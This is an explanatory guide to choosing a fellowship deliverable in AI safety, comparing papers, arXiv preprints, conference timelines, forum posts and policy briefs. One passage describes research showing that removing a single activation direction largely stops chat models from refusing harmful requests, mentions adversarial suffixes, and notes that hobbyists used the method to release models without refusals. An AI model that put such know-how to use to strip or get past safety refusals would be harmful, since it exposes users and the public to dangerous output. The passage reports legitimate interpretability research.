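# Paper, policy brief or forum post: choosing the final deliverable of an AI safety fellowship

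## What fellows are asked to produce, and how each format gets published

An AI safety fellowship is a short research program in which a newcomer works on one project about the risks of advanced AI, mentored by an experienced researcher. Programs call these newcomers fellows, scholars or mentees. Well-known examples are MATS in Berkeley and London, GovAI in London, ERA in Cambridge and the remote program SPAR. Most last ten to thirteen weeks. They end with a talk or a poster, and usually also a piece of written work, called the deliverable. The fellow must choose its form during the program.

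Fellows commonly produce papers, policy briefs or forum posts. A paper presents a question, a method and results to other researchers. Authors often release it first as a preprint, before it has passed peer review, the assessment by other researchers that determines whether a conference or journal accepts it. A policy brief, or policy memo, gives a particular kind of decision-maker the facts, the options and a recommendation, normally in a few pages. A forum post is an article on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, where much of the field's debate takes place and anyone with an account can comment.

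The same project could often take any of these forms. Suppose a fellow has measured how often a language model hides its reasoning from a monitoring system. Machine learning researchers might want the experiment, a regulator drafting reporting rules might want two pages on what to require, and people already working on monitoring would probably like to see the rough results next week. A fellow seldom has time in twelve weeks to serve all three audiences well. The programs have no official positions on which format is best, so the debate is mostly among individual mentors, staff and researchers, in posts and comments.

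### What the programs require

MATS requires the most time of the programs that leave the format open, but it asks for little written work. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the Winter 2027 program work forty hours a week for twelve weeks, "traditionally" submit a research plan midway, and present at a symposium at the end. In the 2025 version, the plan and presentation were compulsory, and a paper submission or blog post was listed as a possible result. The current answer on deliverables doesn't mention papers or blog posts.

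The tracks (the broad research areas people apply to) and the mentors within them set more definite expectations. MATS expects fellows on its theory track to produce "concrete artifacts" by the end, such as papers, technical reports, conceptual write-ups or formal results. These are intended for alignment theorists, relevant teams at the leading AI companies and academic venues for formal work. MATS expects that many theory fellows will still be refining their results after the program.

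The same goes for the projects that Anthropic's researchers supervise. MATS notes that fellows on these projects frequently get money and mentorship afterwards to finish their work, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper." Some MATS papers therefore take longer than twelve weeks. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. The mentors of a biosecurity project on protective equipment instead want findings that inform stockpiling decisions, and fellows who will look for ways to apply them, perhaps by starting an organisation.

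GovAI, which works on AI governance, lists more options in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*: a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, aimed at an audience relevant to the field. Fellows spent the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, which left about ten weeks for research and writing. Research managers and other staff help fellows decide which output would be most valuable.

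ERA requires fellows to give a symposium talk and produce a written output in whatever form "best fits their project". Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists examples such as a policy brief, working paper, audit report, code release or strategy document for a new organisation. ERA judges the work on rigour, clarity and usefulness for decisions. Publication is optional, and ERA names the mentor as the best person to advise on where and when to submit. Ten weeks is a short time in which to publish, but ERA also offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more to continue their work, according to *About the Fellowship*.

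SPAR fellows have the least time. They work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, or roughly 65 to 260 hours, compared with 480 for a full-time MATS fellow. The program ends with a Demo Day, a virtual conference with posters and short talks. On its page for mentors, SPAR requires regular written reports from fellows, which are more progress checks than publications. In 2025 it described these as a mandatory midterm report and final report, with the poster optional. SPAR advertises that most projects lead to papers or preprints, but it does not require one.

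LASR Labs, a full-time program in London, requires an academic-style paper. It expects teams of three or four to go from a research question to a submitted paper in thirteen weeks. Recent cohorts have published at workshops attached to the big machine learning conferences. Each team puts 39 to 52 person-weeks into its paper, while a MATS fellow working alone has twelve. In an earlier round, LASR Labs also asked teams for an accompanying blog post.

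### Putting a paper on arXiv

arXiv is the free repository where most AI researchers post preprints. Posting there used to be close to a formality for anyone with a university email address, and it has become harder in the past year.

Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). An endorser has typically posted two to five papers in the subject between three months and five years ago, according to *How do I become an endorser?*. The endorser confirms that the paper suits the subject area and does not referee it. Most mentors on technical projects will qualify, but a mentor who works in government or at a think tank may well not, in which case the fellow has to find someone else. A mentor who is a co-author and already endorsed can submit the paper themselves.

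Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees then check whether the work is scholarly, original and in the right category. They do not review it as a conference would, and they send no feedback. *Policies for specific content types* lists course projects, proposals for future research, opinion pieces, very short work and undergraduate research among the things arXiv typically turns away. The exclusion of undergraduate research could affect some fellows, since several programs take undergraduates. The other exclusions rule out most policy briefs and many forum posts in their original form.

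arXiv generally posts papers at 20:00 US Eastern time if they arrive by 14:00, according to the *Submission Guidelines*. But the queue has grown. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a small group of authors who submit many poor papers, and said that good ones "can be delayed for days or weeks as a result". A fellow who needs a link for a job or grant application may want to allow extra time.

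The same pressure led to arXiv's monthly limit. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter can send in up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three active at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the rule a stopgap and explains it by the growth in submissions, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Rejected papers count toward the monthly two, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a post objecting that the pace at which science enters the record now depends on volunteers' spare time.

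The limit hardly matters to a fellow with one project, but it can matter to a mentor. It applies to the person who submits, not to every co-author, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A mentor whose four fellows all finish in the same week can therefore post only two of the papers that month. The others have to be submitted from a fellow's own account, which raises the question of endorsement again.

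arXiv lets authors use AI tools if they disclose it, but in May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

### The rule on position papers, and what it does to governance work

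Fellows in governance face an additional obstacle. arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025) requires review articles and position papers in computer science to have passed peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Reviews summarise existing research, and 404 Media describes a position paper as "the academic equivalent of an opinion piece." The rule is easy to read too broadly. 404 Media had to correct its story, which had given the impression that arXiv was refusing computer science papers still under review.

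The Decoder reported that ordinary research papers remain eligible, including those on the social impacts of technology. arXiv says the two restricted types were never officially on its list of accepted types, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion.

arXiv's distinction between research papers and position or review papers matters for AI governance because many governance papers go to the "Computers and Society" section of its computer science category. A fellow who scores forty companies' safety policies against a checklist has a research paper. One who argues that governments should license large training runs has a position paper, and one who surveys existing licensing proposals has a review. Many fellowship projects mix these types, so the outcome depends on how a moderator reads them. Acceptance at a workshop generally does not meet arXiv's requirements, so a position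 paper needs to be accepted by a journal or a main conference. ICML and NeurIPS, two of the large machine learning conferences, have run special tracks for position papers in recent years.

According to the news pages of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper objected that young people, people without much computing power and people outside experienced institutions write a disproportionate share of these papers. That description fits a governance fellow rather well. Another place to post is SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences that also takes work in law. It does not peer-review papers, under its *Moderation Policy* (2025). The Stanford Digital Repository gives Stanford authors a permanent identifier for papers that arXiv will not take. Machine learning researchers are probably less likely to come across a paper in either than on arXiv.

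### Conferences and their calendar

Conference acceptance is slower and runs on fixed dates. The three big machine learning conferences each have one main deadline a year, which in recent years has fallen in late January for ICML, the first half of May for NeurIPS and late September for ICLR. Several reviewers read each anonymous submission, the authors reply to the criticism, and a decision follows three to four months after the deadline. The conference takes place two or three months after that. All three conferences let authors post a preprint in the meantime, so a fellow can put a paper on arXiv while it is under peer review.

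These deadlines fall weeks after the fellowships' main programs end. The MATS Winter 2027 program ends on 10 April, about a month before the usual NeurIPS deadline. GovAI's 2026 summer fellowship ended on 28 August, a month before ICLR's deadline, and the MATS autumn program ended on 4 December, about seven weeks before ICML's. In each case, a fellow has time to polish a nearly finished paper, but only after the main program is over, and may be in another job by the time they hear the result.

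Workshops, which are smaller events attached to a conference, are the quicker option. They usually have a lower bar for acceptance, and their organisers tend to decide within several weeks. Most are non-archival, so the paper does not enter the formal proceedings and the authors can later submit a fuller version to a main conference. This helps explain why the recent successes of LASR Labs, a thirteen-week program, have been at workshops.

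### Forum posts

A forum post reaches readers fastest. LessWrong moderators review a new user's first contribution before it appears, and they reject newcomers' posts that seem to be mostly written by a language model. The review can take a few days. After that, the user's posts go live immediately. Moderators decide separately whether to put a post on the front page, and readers' votes largely determine how long it stays prominent. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism community and carries more governance work, also screens newcomers.

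The Alignment Forum is more selective. Only members can post there directly, and membership is small and mostly by invitation. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, so a fellow who isn't a member usually publishes on LessWrong first, and the Alignment Forum's moderators or established members can then promote the post. Having a mentor who is already a member helps.

### Policy briefs

A fellow can publish a policy brief through a host organisation or deliver it directly to its readers. Briefs have no equivalent of arXiv or the conference calendar. A host, such as a think tank, edits and checks the brief, then publishes it under its own name. How long that takes depends on the host. To deliver a brief directly, the fellow emails it to an official, brings it to a meeting or submits it to a government consultation. Direct delivery needs no one's approval, but the brief may go unread.

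Access to policymakers therefore largely takes the place of the moderators and reviewers that other formats go through, and a program can provide some of that access. ERA has held an AI policy event at the House of Lords, for example, and GovAI's researchers work closely with people in government. Timing also matters, because a consultation's closing date is unrelated to the fellowship's.

| Format | Gatekeeper | Usual delay | Main reader |
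|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint on arXiv | An endorser for first-time submitters, then volunteer moderators | Hours, sometimes weeks | Researchers |
| Workshop paper | The workshop's reviewers | Several weeks from the deadline | Researchers in one subfield |
| Main conference paper | Peer reviewers and conference chairs | Three to four months from the deadline | Machine learning researchers |
| Forum post | Site moderators, mainly for newcomers | Minutes, or a few days for a first post | People already working on AI safety |
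| Policy brief | The host's editors, or nobody if the fellow delivers it directly | A day if direct, longer through a host | Officials and their advisers |

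## The case for a paper, and what a paper costs

Supporters of papers think the extra readers justify the longer wait and the extra gatekeepers. Jan Brauner, an AI researcher, made a modest version of this case on LessWrong in 2022. He thought much of the research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would look normal on arXiv and should be posted there too, though he didn't think this was true of most LessWrong posts. Academic search tools would then find the research, and other researchers could cite it without sending their readers to an unfamiliar forum. More people outside the AI safety community would read it and build on it, and each new citation would bring in more readers. Brauner expected a conference paper to increase these benefits further but take much more effort.

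One reply came from a former research consultant who had summarised evidence for decision-makers in industry and government, and who had almost always left out work that wasn't on Google Scholar or in the publication repositories. So a governance fellow who doesn't post to arXiv can lose readers too, even if no official browses it.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, went further in 2023. He described conversations with safety researchers outside academia, who saw little point in papers because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger answered that they couldn't know who else might help. Machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety as AI improved, and some had expertise the field lacked. The safety researchers then objected that they had no time and didn't know how to write such papers. Krueger concluded that the problem was their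 incentives, and that funders might need to make grants conditional on legible output, meaning work that outsiders can read and judge. He also suspected that researchers benefit from not publishing, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody better qualified criticizes their work.

Many readers disliked that last suggestion, and Steven Byrnes, who publishes mostly on forums, doubted that the time was well spent. A researcher who writes for both journals and forums defended Krueger on different grounds, arguing that most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little.

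This argument fits established researchers better than fellows. Krueger had in mind people who already had collaborators and funding. A newcomer usually has neither, and a paper might help to get them, so the selfish and unselfish reasons to publish mostly coincide. Neel Nanda makes roughly this exception in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and has supervised more than twenty papers. He thinks doing work people respect matters more in AI safety than getting into conferences. But he finds it plausible that first-author papers at top conferences give a newcomer a real boost, "especially your first 1-2 papers".

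In 2026 a facilitator on a technical course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, gave career changers similar advice on LessWrong. The facilitator called a paper at a machine learning conference a reasonable first goal, arguing that good research requires skilled colleagues and that publications help people join them. But the post is mainly a warning against writing one alone. Most papers at NeurIPS 2025 had four or more authors. A beginner working alone may choose a problem that is unimportant or too hard, and may not find out for weeks. The facilitator recommends joining a team through SPAR or a similar part-time program.

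### Turning a forum post into a paper

Brauner thought that submitting a finished post to arXiv could take less than an hour if it already read like a research article. A mathematician with 28 papers there put it at under fifteen minutes. Those figures cover only the upload, and the rewriting can take far longer. One conceptual post, on why people work on agent foundations (the theory of how very capable agents would reason and choose), took perhaps 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading and thinking. Its author logged another 89 hours turning it into an arXiv paper, and a co-author estimated a further 20 to 60.

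The conversion therefore took 109 to 149 hours, at least five times as long as writing the post. A fellow with 400 hours would spend 27% to 37% of the program on it. The co-author didn't consider most of this time wasted, since much of it went into new text, figures and references that improved the work. Making the tone more scholarly and adjusting the margins didn't improve it.

The same co-author had earlier helped turn a post about Goodhart's law into a paper. The law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming at it. The conversion took several people about a hundred hours in total, and by 2022 the paper had 57 citations. The agent foundations paper got less attention.

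Another commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that work taking less than 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv, and that a first research project usually won't be good enough. The Goodhart post took well under 300 hours, so the rule has exceptions. But a full-time fellow exceeds the 300-hour threshold by only about 100 hours, and most SPAR fellows working alone wouldn't reach it.

arXiv may also say no. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, studied small neural networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, an effect called grokking. They worked out the method one network had learned for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Nanda saved the post as a PDF and submitted it, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post. He paid someone about $200 to typeset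 it in LaTeX, the standard software for technical papers, and arXiv rejected that version as well, this time without a reason.

arXiv eventually posted the work in January 2023, after three more authors had joined, two of them at the University of California, Berkeley, and the group had rewritten it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides training into three phases: the network memorises the examples, then builds a general mechanism, then clears away the memorised answers. The apparently sudden jump in accuracy comes in the last phase, when the network has already learned the mechanism. ICLR accepted the paper that year, and Nanda and colleagues presented it in a talk there as one of the top 25% of papers. Nobody outside arXiv can tell whether the rewriting, the layout or the new authors' affiliations changed the moderators'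 minds.

Nanda later reviewed the episode in a comment under the original post. The paper had gathered more than a hundred citations in under a year, though he thought a decent share were routine. He thought academic publication probably accounted for less than half of the work's benefit in drawing people into the field, and that a widely shared Twitter thread had done more to make people aware of it. But publication made the work easier to cite and more respectable. The writing, ideas and experiments also improved, largely thanks to his co-author Lawrence Chan. Nanda found academic conventions tedious and wasn't sure whether they were worth it. Chan did almost all the work of meeting them, and few fellows will have a co-author willing to do that.

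### How many hours a new paper needs

A fellow who starts a paper from scratch needs time for the research as well. The BlueDot facilitator estimated that a typical NeurIPS paper with four authors takes about four months, with a senior scientist working 2 to 5 hours a week and the other three authors working 15 to 20 hours a week each. If four months is seventeen weeks, the total is roughly 800 to 1,100 hours.

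The autumn 2026 program at MATS lasted ten weeks, which gives a full-time fellow about 400 hours. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Who does the work | Hours available | Share of a NeurIPS paper (800–1,100 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One full-time fellow, ten weeks | 400 | 36–50% |
| One full-time fellow, twelve weeks | 480 | 44–60% |
| Part-time team of three, 15–20 hours a week each, thirteen weeks | 585–780 | 53–98% |
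| LASR Labs team of three or four, thirteen weeks | 1,560–2,080 | 142–260% |

These are all rough estimates. The figure of 800 to 1,100 hours is based on one person's judgement of what is typical, not on logged time. The table also treats a beginner's hour as equal to an experienced engineer's and leaves out the time teams spend coordinating. The total may be falling as researchers hand more of the work to AI. LASR Labs now offers its fellows guidance on automating research.

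Even so, a fellow working alone would need 20 to 28 full-time weeks, 10 to 18 more than a ten-week program provides. A six-month extension like those MATS offers would cover the difference. Without an extension, a fellow can finish the paper unpaid in the evenings, or plan something smaller from the start, such as a workshop paper or a preprint.

Writing also takes a big share of the time. Nanda recommends switching from research to writing a month before a conference deadline. In a ten-week program, that leaves about six weeks to choose a question, run the experiments and check them. However, he thinks one important claim with strong evidence can be enough for a great paper. He also advises beginners to choose projects with an obvious story, such as a new method beating the best existing one on a standard measure.

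Part-time teams come close to the total but may not reach it in thirteen weeks. The facilitator allows for this and expects fellows to work for three to five months, or longer when a project is good enough to publish.

After a first week of comparing projects and forming teams, a LASR Labs team has 1,440 to 1,920 hours for its paper, which is more than enough on this estimate. LASR Labs says NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. That is consistent with the estimate, though it may mean only two papers, since cohorts have about 12 to 16 people.

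However, team members have to share the credit. Each LASR fellow puts in about 520 hours and shares the paper with two or three others. Nanda's remark about careers was about first authors, and most team members won't be one unless they agree to share the position.

### Publications and careers at MATS

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs, so its figures are the best available check on the career argument, and they offer it some support. When the summer 2023 program ended, 75% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), more than named any other obstacle. That share was higher than at the beginning, perhaps because fellows had learned what employers look for. But the research phase had lasted only eight weeks, so few could have published anything yet. The answers also reflect fellows'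 beliefs about hiring, which employers may not share.

MATS ran a later survey in 2024 of alumni from its first four programs, and 72 responded, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%). 78% were working on alignment, in a job or internship or independently, so at least a tenth of respondents were doing alignment work without having published any.

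MATS also asked alumni how the program had helped them in job applications. Respondents most often cited better research or technical skills (49%), followed by legible career capital (38%). The second category presumably includes papers, but it also includes the program's name. One respondent wrote that their new skills and workshop paper "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment." People whose careers have gone well are probably more willing to answer such a survey, so the 54% who didn't respond may have had less success.

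More recent figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis on a website separate from MATS's own. Its author wrote it to help plan the autumn 2026 intake and reports using internal application records, mentor evaluations and survey answers. The detail suggests it probably came from someone inside or close to MATS, but MATS doesn't appear to have confirmed it, so the official figures deserve more weight.

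The analysis includes a survey that 123 MATS alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. Asked how the program had helped them, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills top this list, but the author concludes that alumni name skills less often than connections and credentials. The gap between 32 and 30 is too small to rank skills above a stronger résumé. Alumni chose whether to take part, and the author warns that the successful ones are overrepresented.

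*Do application features predict post-program publications?* also counts publications by cohort. In cohort 9.0, 12 of the 87 fellows have at least one, compared with 31 of 33 in cohort 6.1. The author notes that the recent group had about six months to publish and the older one about two years. Cohort 6.1 also probably consists of fellows who stayed on with extra time and funding, since MATS has used numbers ending in .1 for its extensions. Adding cohort 6.0, where 26 of 42 had published, gives 57 of 75, or 76%. So most MATS fellows seem to publish eventually, but few do within six months. A fellow who needs something to show employers in the month after the program shouldn't count on a published paper.

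In its 2026 call for applicants, MATS reported that more than 500 researchers had taken part in its program and co-authored over 200 papers, with more than 12,300 citations. That is about two papers for every five people, though most papers have several authors.

### The missing comparison group

We can't tell from these numbers what the same people would have done without the program. An evaluation specialist raised this on the EA Forum in 2026 after auditing 17 AI safety talent programs. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. The specialist praised MATS as one of the more transparent programs, but pointed to another of its survey results, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway.

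The author proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the program. After eighteen months, evaluators could check who was working full-time on AI safety and who had published. Most of this information is public, and the programs already have the application scores.

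Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. He cited the 78% of surveyed alumni who thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. The audit's author had already objected to combining those two answers, which express quite different degrees of confidence. Kidd answered a suggestion that MATS admit some strong applicants at random by saying that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

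Other commenters worried that a few exceptional fellows account for most of a program's impact, in which case a study of borderline applicants would miss them. The author answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Small cohorts are a harder problem, and the author suggested pooling data from several programs.

The proposed study would be worth doing, but it would measure the effect of getting into a program, not of finishing it with a paper. To measure the effect of a paper, researchers would have to compare similar fellows who chose different formats, and account for the likelihood that stronger projects become papers more often. Even then, conference acceptance would be a noisy measure of success. When NeurIPS sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Nanda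 cites this experiment as evidence against peer review.

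## The case for a forum post, and how good its feedback is

The case for forum posts starts with the time that writing a paper takes away from a fellow's research. Steven Byrnes made this argument in a 2023 reply to Krueger. He accepted that some projects are worth taking to a conference, but thought that for other people and projects, a conference paper would at least halve the time left for working things out and explaining them to other safety researchers. He expected the loss to be much greater when the hope of acceptance changed what someone worked on.

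Like Krueger, Byrnes wanted machine learning researchers to hear about safety work. But anyone who can write a conference paper can also write a post without the safety community's jargon, and he guessed that such a post would be about as likely to reach them, in far less time. Many conference papers get few readers. For authors who want something that looks serious and is easy to cite, he suggested arXiv without peer review.

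Byrnes's evidence was his own experience with neuroscientists. In two years of full-time alignment work, he had published no peer-reviewed papers on it. Instead he wrote posts aimed at neuroscientists, and sometimes emailed the ones whose work he discussed to ask for comments before publishing. He was confident that many more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on papers. Nobody has checked this, and much of the effect probably came from the emails, so a fellow who publishes a post and waits for readers is doing only part of what Byrnes did.

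David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, similarly called Byrnes unusually proactive and thought most people in the community would struggle to copy him. Byrnes also has a PhD. Manheim thought that early-career researchers without one, a group that includes many fellows, find it hard to be taken seriously unless they have a more legible record.

Manheim also worried that people who write only informally can believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly dismiss their work as a repeat of research they had never heard of. A commenter from outside the community gave the example of LessWrong discussions of "semiotic physics", which applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as though the idea were new.

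The two men agreed more about arXiv than about conferences, since Manheim also recommended starting with a preprint. But arXiv's moderators don't give authors feedback, so a preprint can repeat earlier work as easily as a forum post can. Manheim's solution was to submit the paper to a journal as well, then decide whether to continue after reading the reviews.

### Comments instead of peer review

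Some forum writers think comments can replace peer review. Wei Dai argued this in 2017 in *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review*. On a forum, every specialist can see all the new work in their field, and only one of them has to notice a promising post and comment on it for others to take a look. Commenters also have a reason to be careful, because everyone can see what they wrote. Dai doubted that he would have developed updateless decision theory, his account of how a rational agent should choose, without the motivation and feedback he got from forums and mailing lists.

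He didn't want funders to rely on either system alone. He expected forum discussions to become political if grants depended on them. He also opposed making academic publication a condition of funding, roughly the policy Krueger proposed six years later.

Two people who replied to Dai described problems that matter to a newcomer. One, a regular contributor, found it very discouraging to post and get no response, and assumed that less established writers felt this more. Another said that two anonymous reviewers had greatly improved an article of theirs by finding important flaws. The reviewers had to answer set questions and write a couple of pages each, and the author suspected that they would have ignored the same article online. Dai's system needs one interested specialist, and nobody is responsible for finding one.

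Adam Shimi treated this problem as more serious in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021). He thought conference reviewers would give useful comments on machine learning but would seldom judge a paper on what it contributed to alignment. He also thought posts on the Alignment Forum rarely got criticism as deep as a peer review. The thorough criticism he knew of took place in private Google documents, where researchers comment on one another's drafts. Newcomers who don't know those researchers miss out on it.

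Some commenters thought less highly of peer review. One, who had written several physics papers, had received only one useful correction from reviewers, for a typo in an equation. Another thought the most valuable comments suggest combining one idea with another, and that these come up more often in shared drafts and comment threads than in formal reviews. But this second commenter rarely commented on the Alignment Forum, because they avoided it for months at a time to concentrate on research. By the time they caught up, a two-month-old post no longer seemed worth a detailed reply.

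Several people also thought Shimi's journal would come too early, because a new journal would have little prestige and might cut safety researchers off from the rest of machine learning. One guessed that only about two great papers a year were failing to get into top AI venues, and thought nobody should start a journal until that number was above twenty.

Such a journal now exists. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. At that point its website showed four papers under review, two of them still without a reviewer, and no published papers. The journal follows a smaller experiment by ILIAD, an alignment conference series whose first proceedings contained nine workshop papers.

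The Alignment Journal's founders describe forum feedback much as Shimi did. In their comparison of venues, they call it extremely uneven and say that posts often get no deep expert review unless they are among the most popular. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they add that attention can follow trends and hype. They were arguing for a new venue, so they had reason to dwell on the faults of the old ones. Their budget is perhaps better evidence of how scarce expert criticism is. Before the launch, they thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. Under one draft pay scale, a reviewer would earn $600 for sending a standard report on a twenty-page paper within three weeks, and fellows who post on a forum are hoping that somebody will do similar work for free.

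Few fellows will be able to use the Alignment Journal. Under its scope statement, papers should make claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors reject benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations that make no theoretical or conceptual advance and interpretability results that only report what the researchers found in a model. They are unlikely to consider governance papers for now. Those rules probably exclude a large share of fellowship projects, though work from a theory track like MATS's could fit well. The journal also normally requires a preprint on arXiv or a similar repository, so a forum post alone doesn't qualify.

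### What a post brings back

The most direct evidence on fellowships comes from a staff member of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a research fellowship. They wrote on LessWrong that CBAI might push its fellows to publish results there or on X, and asked about other people's experiences to avoid basing their advice only on their own.

They had gained most from the contacts. Three interpretability start-ups had approached them because of their posts, though none of the jobs appealed to them. They had also written to more than ten people whose posts they liked, and two of those contacts led to research. They messaged Lee Sharkey about sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's activity into parts that people can interpret, and this led them to co-author a paper with Sharkey and a MATS fellow. A comment on someone else's post led to a collaboration on a different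 method a year later.

Both collaborations started when the staff member read other people's posts and got in touch. So a post can help collaborators find its author, but a fellow could contact an author in the same way without having posted anything. The staff member also knew Sharkey slightly from an earlier program, but thought he would have replied to a stranger.

Posting had also made them better at explaining their work. After working out a clear explanation for a post, they found the research easier to discuss in person, and they could reuse the post's pictures and structure in talks, posters and papers.

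They were less impressed by the criticism. They received some interesting ideas through LessWrong but no great feedback on the research itself. Most of the good ideas came from conversations of half an hour or more, on calls or in person.

Another researcher replied with a similar experience. Their LessWrong posts had brought questions, and private messages from people who had used the research, but no technical advice. They got technical advice on X, where a collaborator had posted the work. They still favoured posting, because even a little indirect feedback comes much sooner than citations. They added that authors may leave informal intuitions out of a paper, some of which turn out to be important.

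These are two people's recollections, and both already liked forums, but neither could point to valuable technical criticism on LessWrong. That fits what Shimi and the journal's founders say. A fellow can reasonably expect a post to come out quickly and perhaps to bring some useful contacts. For criticism, it seems safer to send a draft to a few people and ask each for a call. Nanda finds it much faster and easier to comment on a bullet-point outline than on eight pages of dense prose, so the fellow can ask for comments on an outline well before finishing the draft.

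A lack of response is weak evidence about a post's quality. An EA Forum writer who defends modest, little-read posts described how easily readers can ignore excellent ones. One reply suggested that timing is part of the reason, since a post may do well because it reached the front page on a quiet day. Another commenter admitted to being more likely to read a post by someone they know, though they try not to give this too much weight. A post with few votes still turns up in searches and under its topic tag, where people working on the same subject are likely to find it.

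### Forum writing and hiring

In the same EA Forum discussion, one commenter reported that they and hiring managers they work with had invited applications from people, and hired some, after seeing their personal writing on the forum and elsewhere. The commenter described such writing as a hard-to-fake signal of "intellectual investment and productivity", but warned that it doesn't guarantee a job. Another commenter said that employers want people who care about the quality of their work, and that someone who regularly writes about serious topics in their spare time, for almost no reward, probably does.

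That reasoning applies better to regular writing than to a fellow's final post, which the fellow may have written on a stipend because the program expected some output. Several short posts during the program, or regular comments on other people's research, would come closer to what these commenters value. One commenter thought a few good comments would be enough for regular readers to start recognising a name.

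Employers outside the community may see it differently. An academic in the discussion enjoyed writing blog posts more than papers but trusted blog posts much less, including their own, because nobody had made the author back up every claim. None of the commenters gave figures for how often forum writing leads to a job, so their comments are weaker evidence than even the MATS surveys.

### Posting first and writing the paper later

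A fellow can also post the results during the program and write the paper afterwards. The post gives the fellow something public to show early, and they can reuse some of its text and figures in the paper, though the rewriting may still take a hundred hours or more.

One example is a study of why chat models refuse harmful requests. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began it in SPAR and posted early experiments with one model on LessWrong in December 2023. The work continued that winter in Nanda's group at MATS, and a team of five posted the main result on 27 April 2024. The average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions gave them a single direction in the space of possible activity. When they removed that direction, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones as well.

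The preprint appeared on 17 June, 51 days after the post. NeurIPS, which had a submission deadline of 22 May, accepted the paper in September. The paper kept the post's central claim, tested it on 13 open models and measured how removing the direction affected the models' other abilities. It also analysed adversarial suffixes, strings of text that can stop a model from refusing. Arditi had told a commenter in April that the team left its work on such attacks out of the post to keep it short.

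The comments did provide one check that Manheim might have expected only from reviewers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, passed on a complaint that an earlier paper had already shown the same effect and that the team should cite it, and the team's paper does. But this was a popular post from a well-known group, so the quick response is weak evidence of what an unknown fellow would get. Two other researchers became co-authors of the paper, but they had helped before the post went up, and the post thanked them for their conversations and review.

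The post also spread the method quickly. Before the preprint came out, hobbyists were already using it to publish versions of open models that no longer refused requests. The team had judged that the post added no new risk, because people could already remove these safeguards cheaply by further training. The risk may be less clear in other projects, and a forum has no editor to ask about it. Shimi advised settling such worries before putting research anywhere on the internet, since a paywall or a journal won't stop it from spreading.

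This project had advantages that many fellows lack. The team had experienced supervisors and announced the post as a preview of a paper it already planned. It also had time, because that cohort's MATS extension, from 1 April to 25 July, covered both the post and the preprint.

The plan can fail if the fellow doesn't get an extension. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows in that cohort who applied for one. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and funding they had secured themselves. Almost all who stayed did so because their research had only just gained momentum in the ten-week program and was far from publishable. Even with the extra four months, about a quarter of them published nothing.

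A fellow who leaves for a job or a degree instead of an extension may never find time to write the paper, and their co-authors may have moved on too. The post is then the only public record of the project. If the fellow left the methods for the paper, other researchers can't check the result or build on it. A fellow who isn't sure of an extension should therefore include the methods, the limitations and the closest earlier work in the post, and publish the code with it if that is safe. The post will take longer to write, but much of it can go straight into a paper if there is time for one later.

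Posting first also makes less sense when a conference deadline is a week or two away and the paper is nearly done. The fellow can submit the paper, put it on arXiv, and write a short post about it afterwards.

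## The case for a policy brief, and whether officials use it

Papers and forum posts mostly reach other researchers, who often can't act on a policy finding. A researcher who supervised ERA fellows in the summer of 2024 considered the lack of a clear audience one of the most common reasons projects aren't useful. Someone chooses an interesting topic, works on it for months, writes 20 to 50 pages and then realises that nobody in particular can use them.

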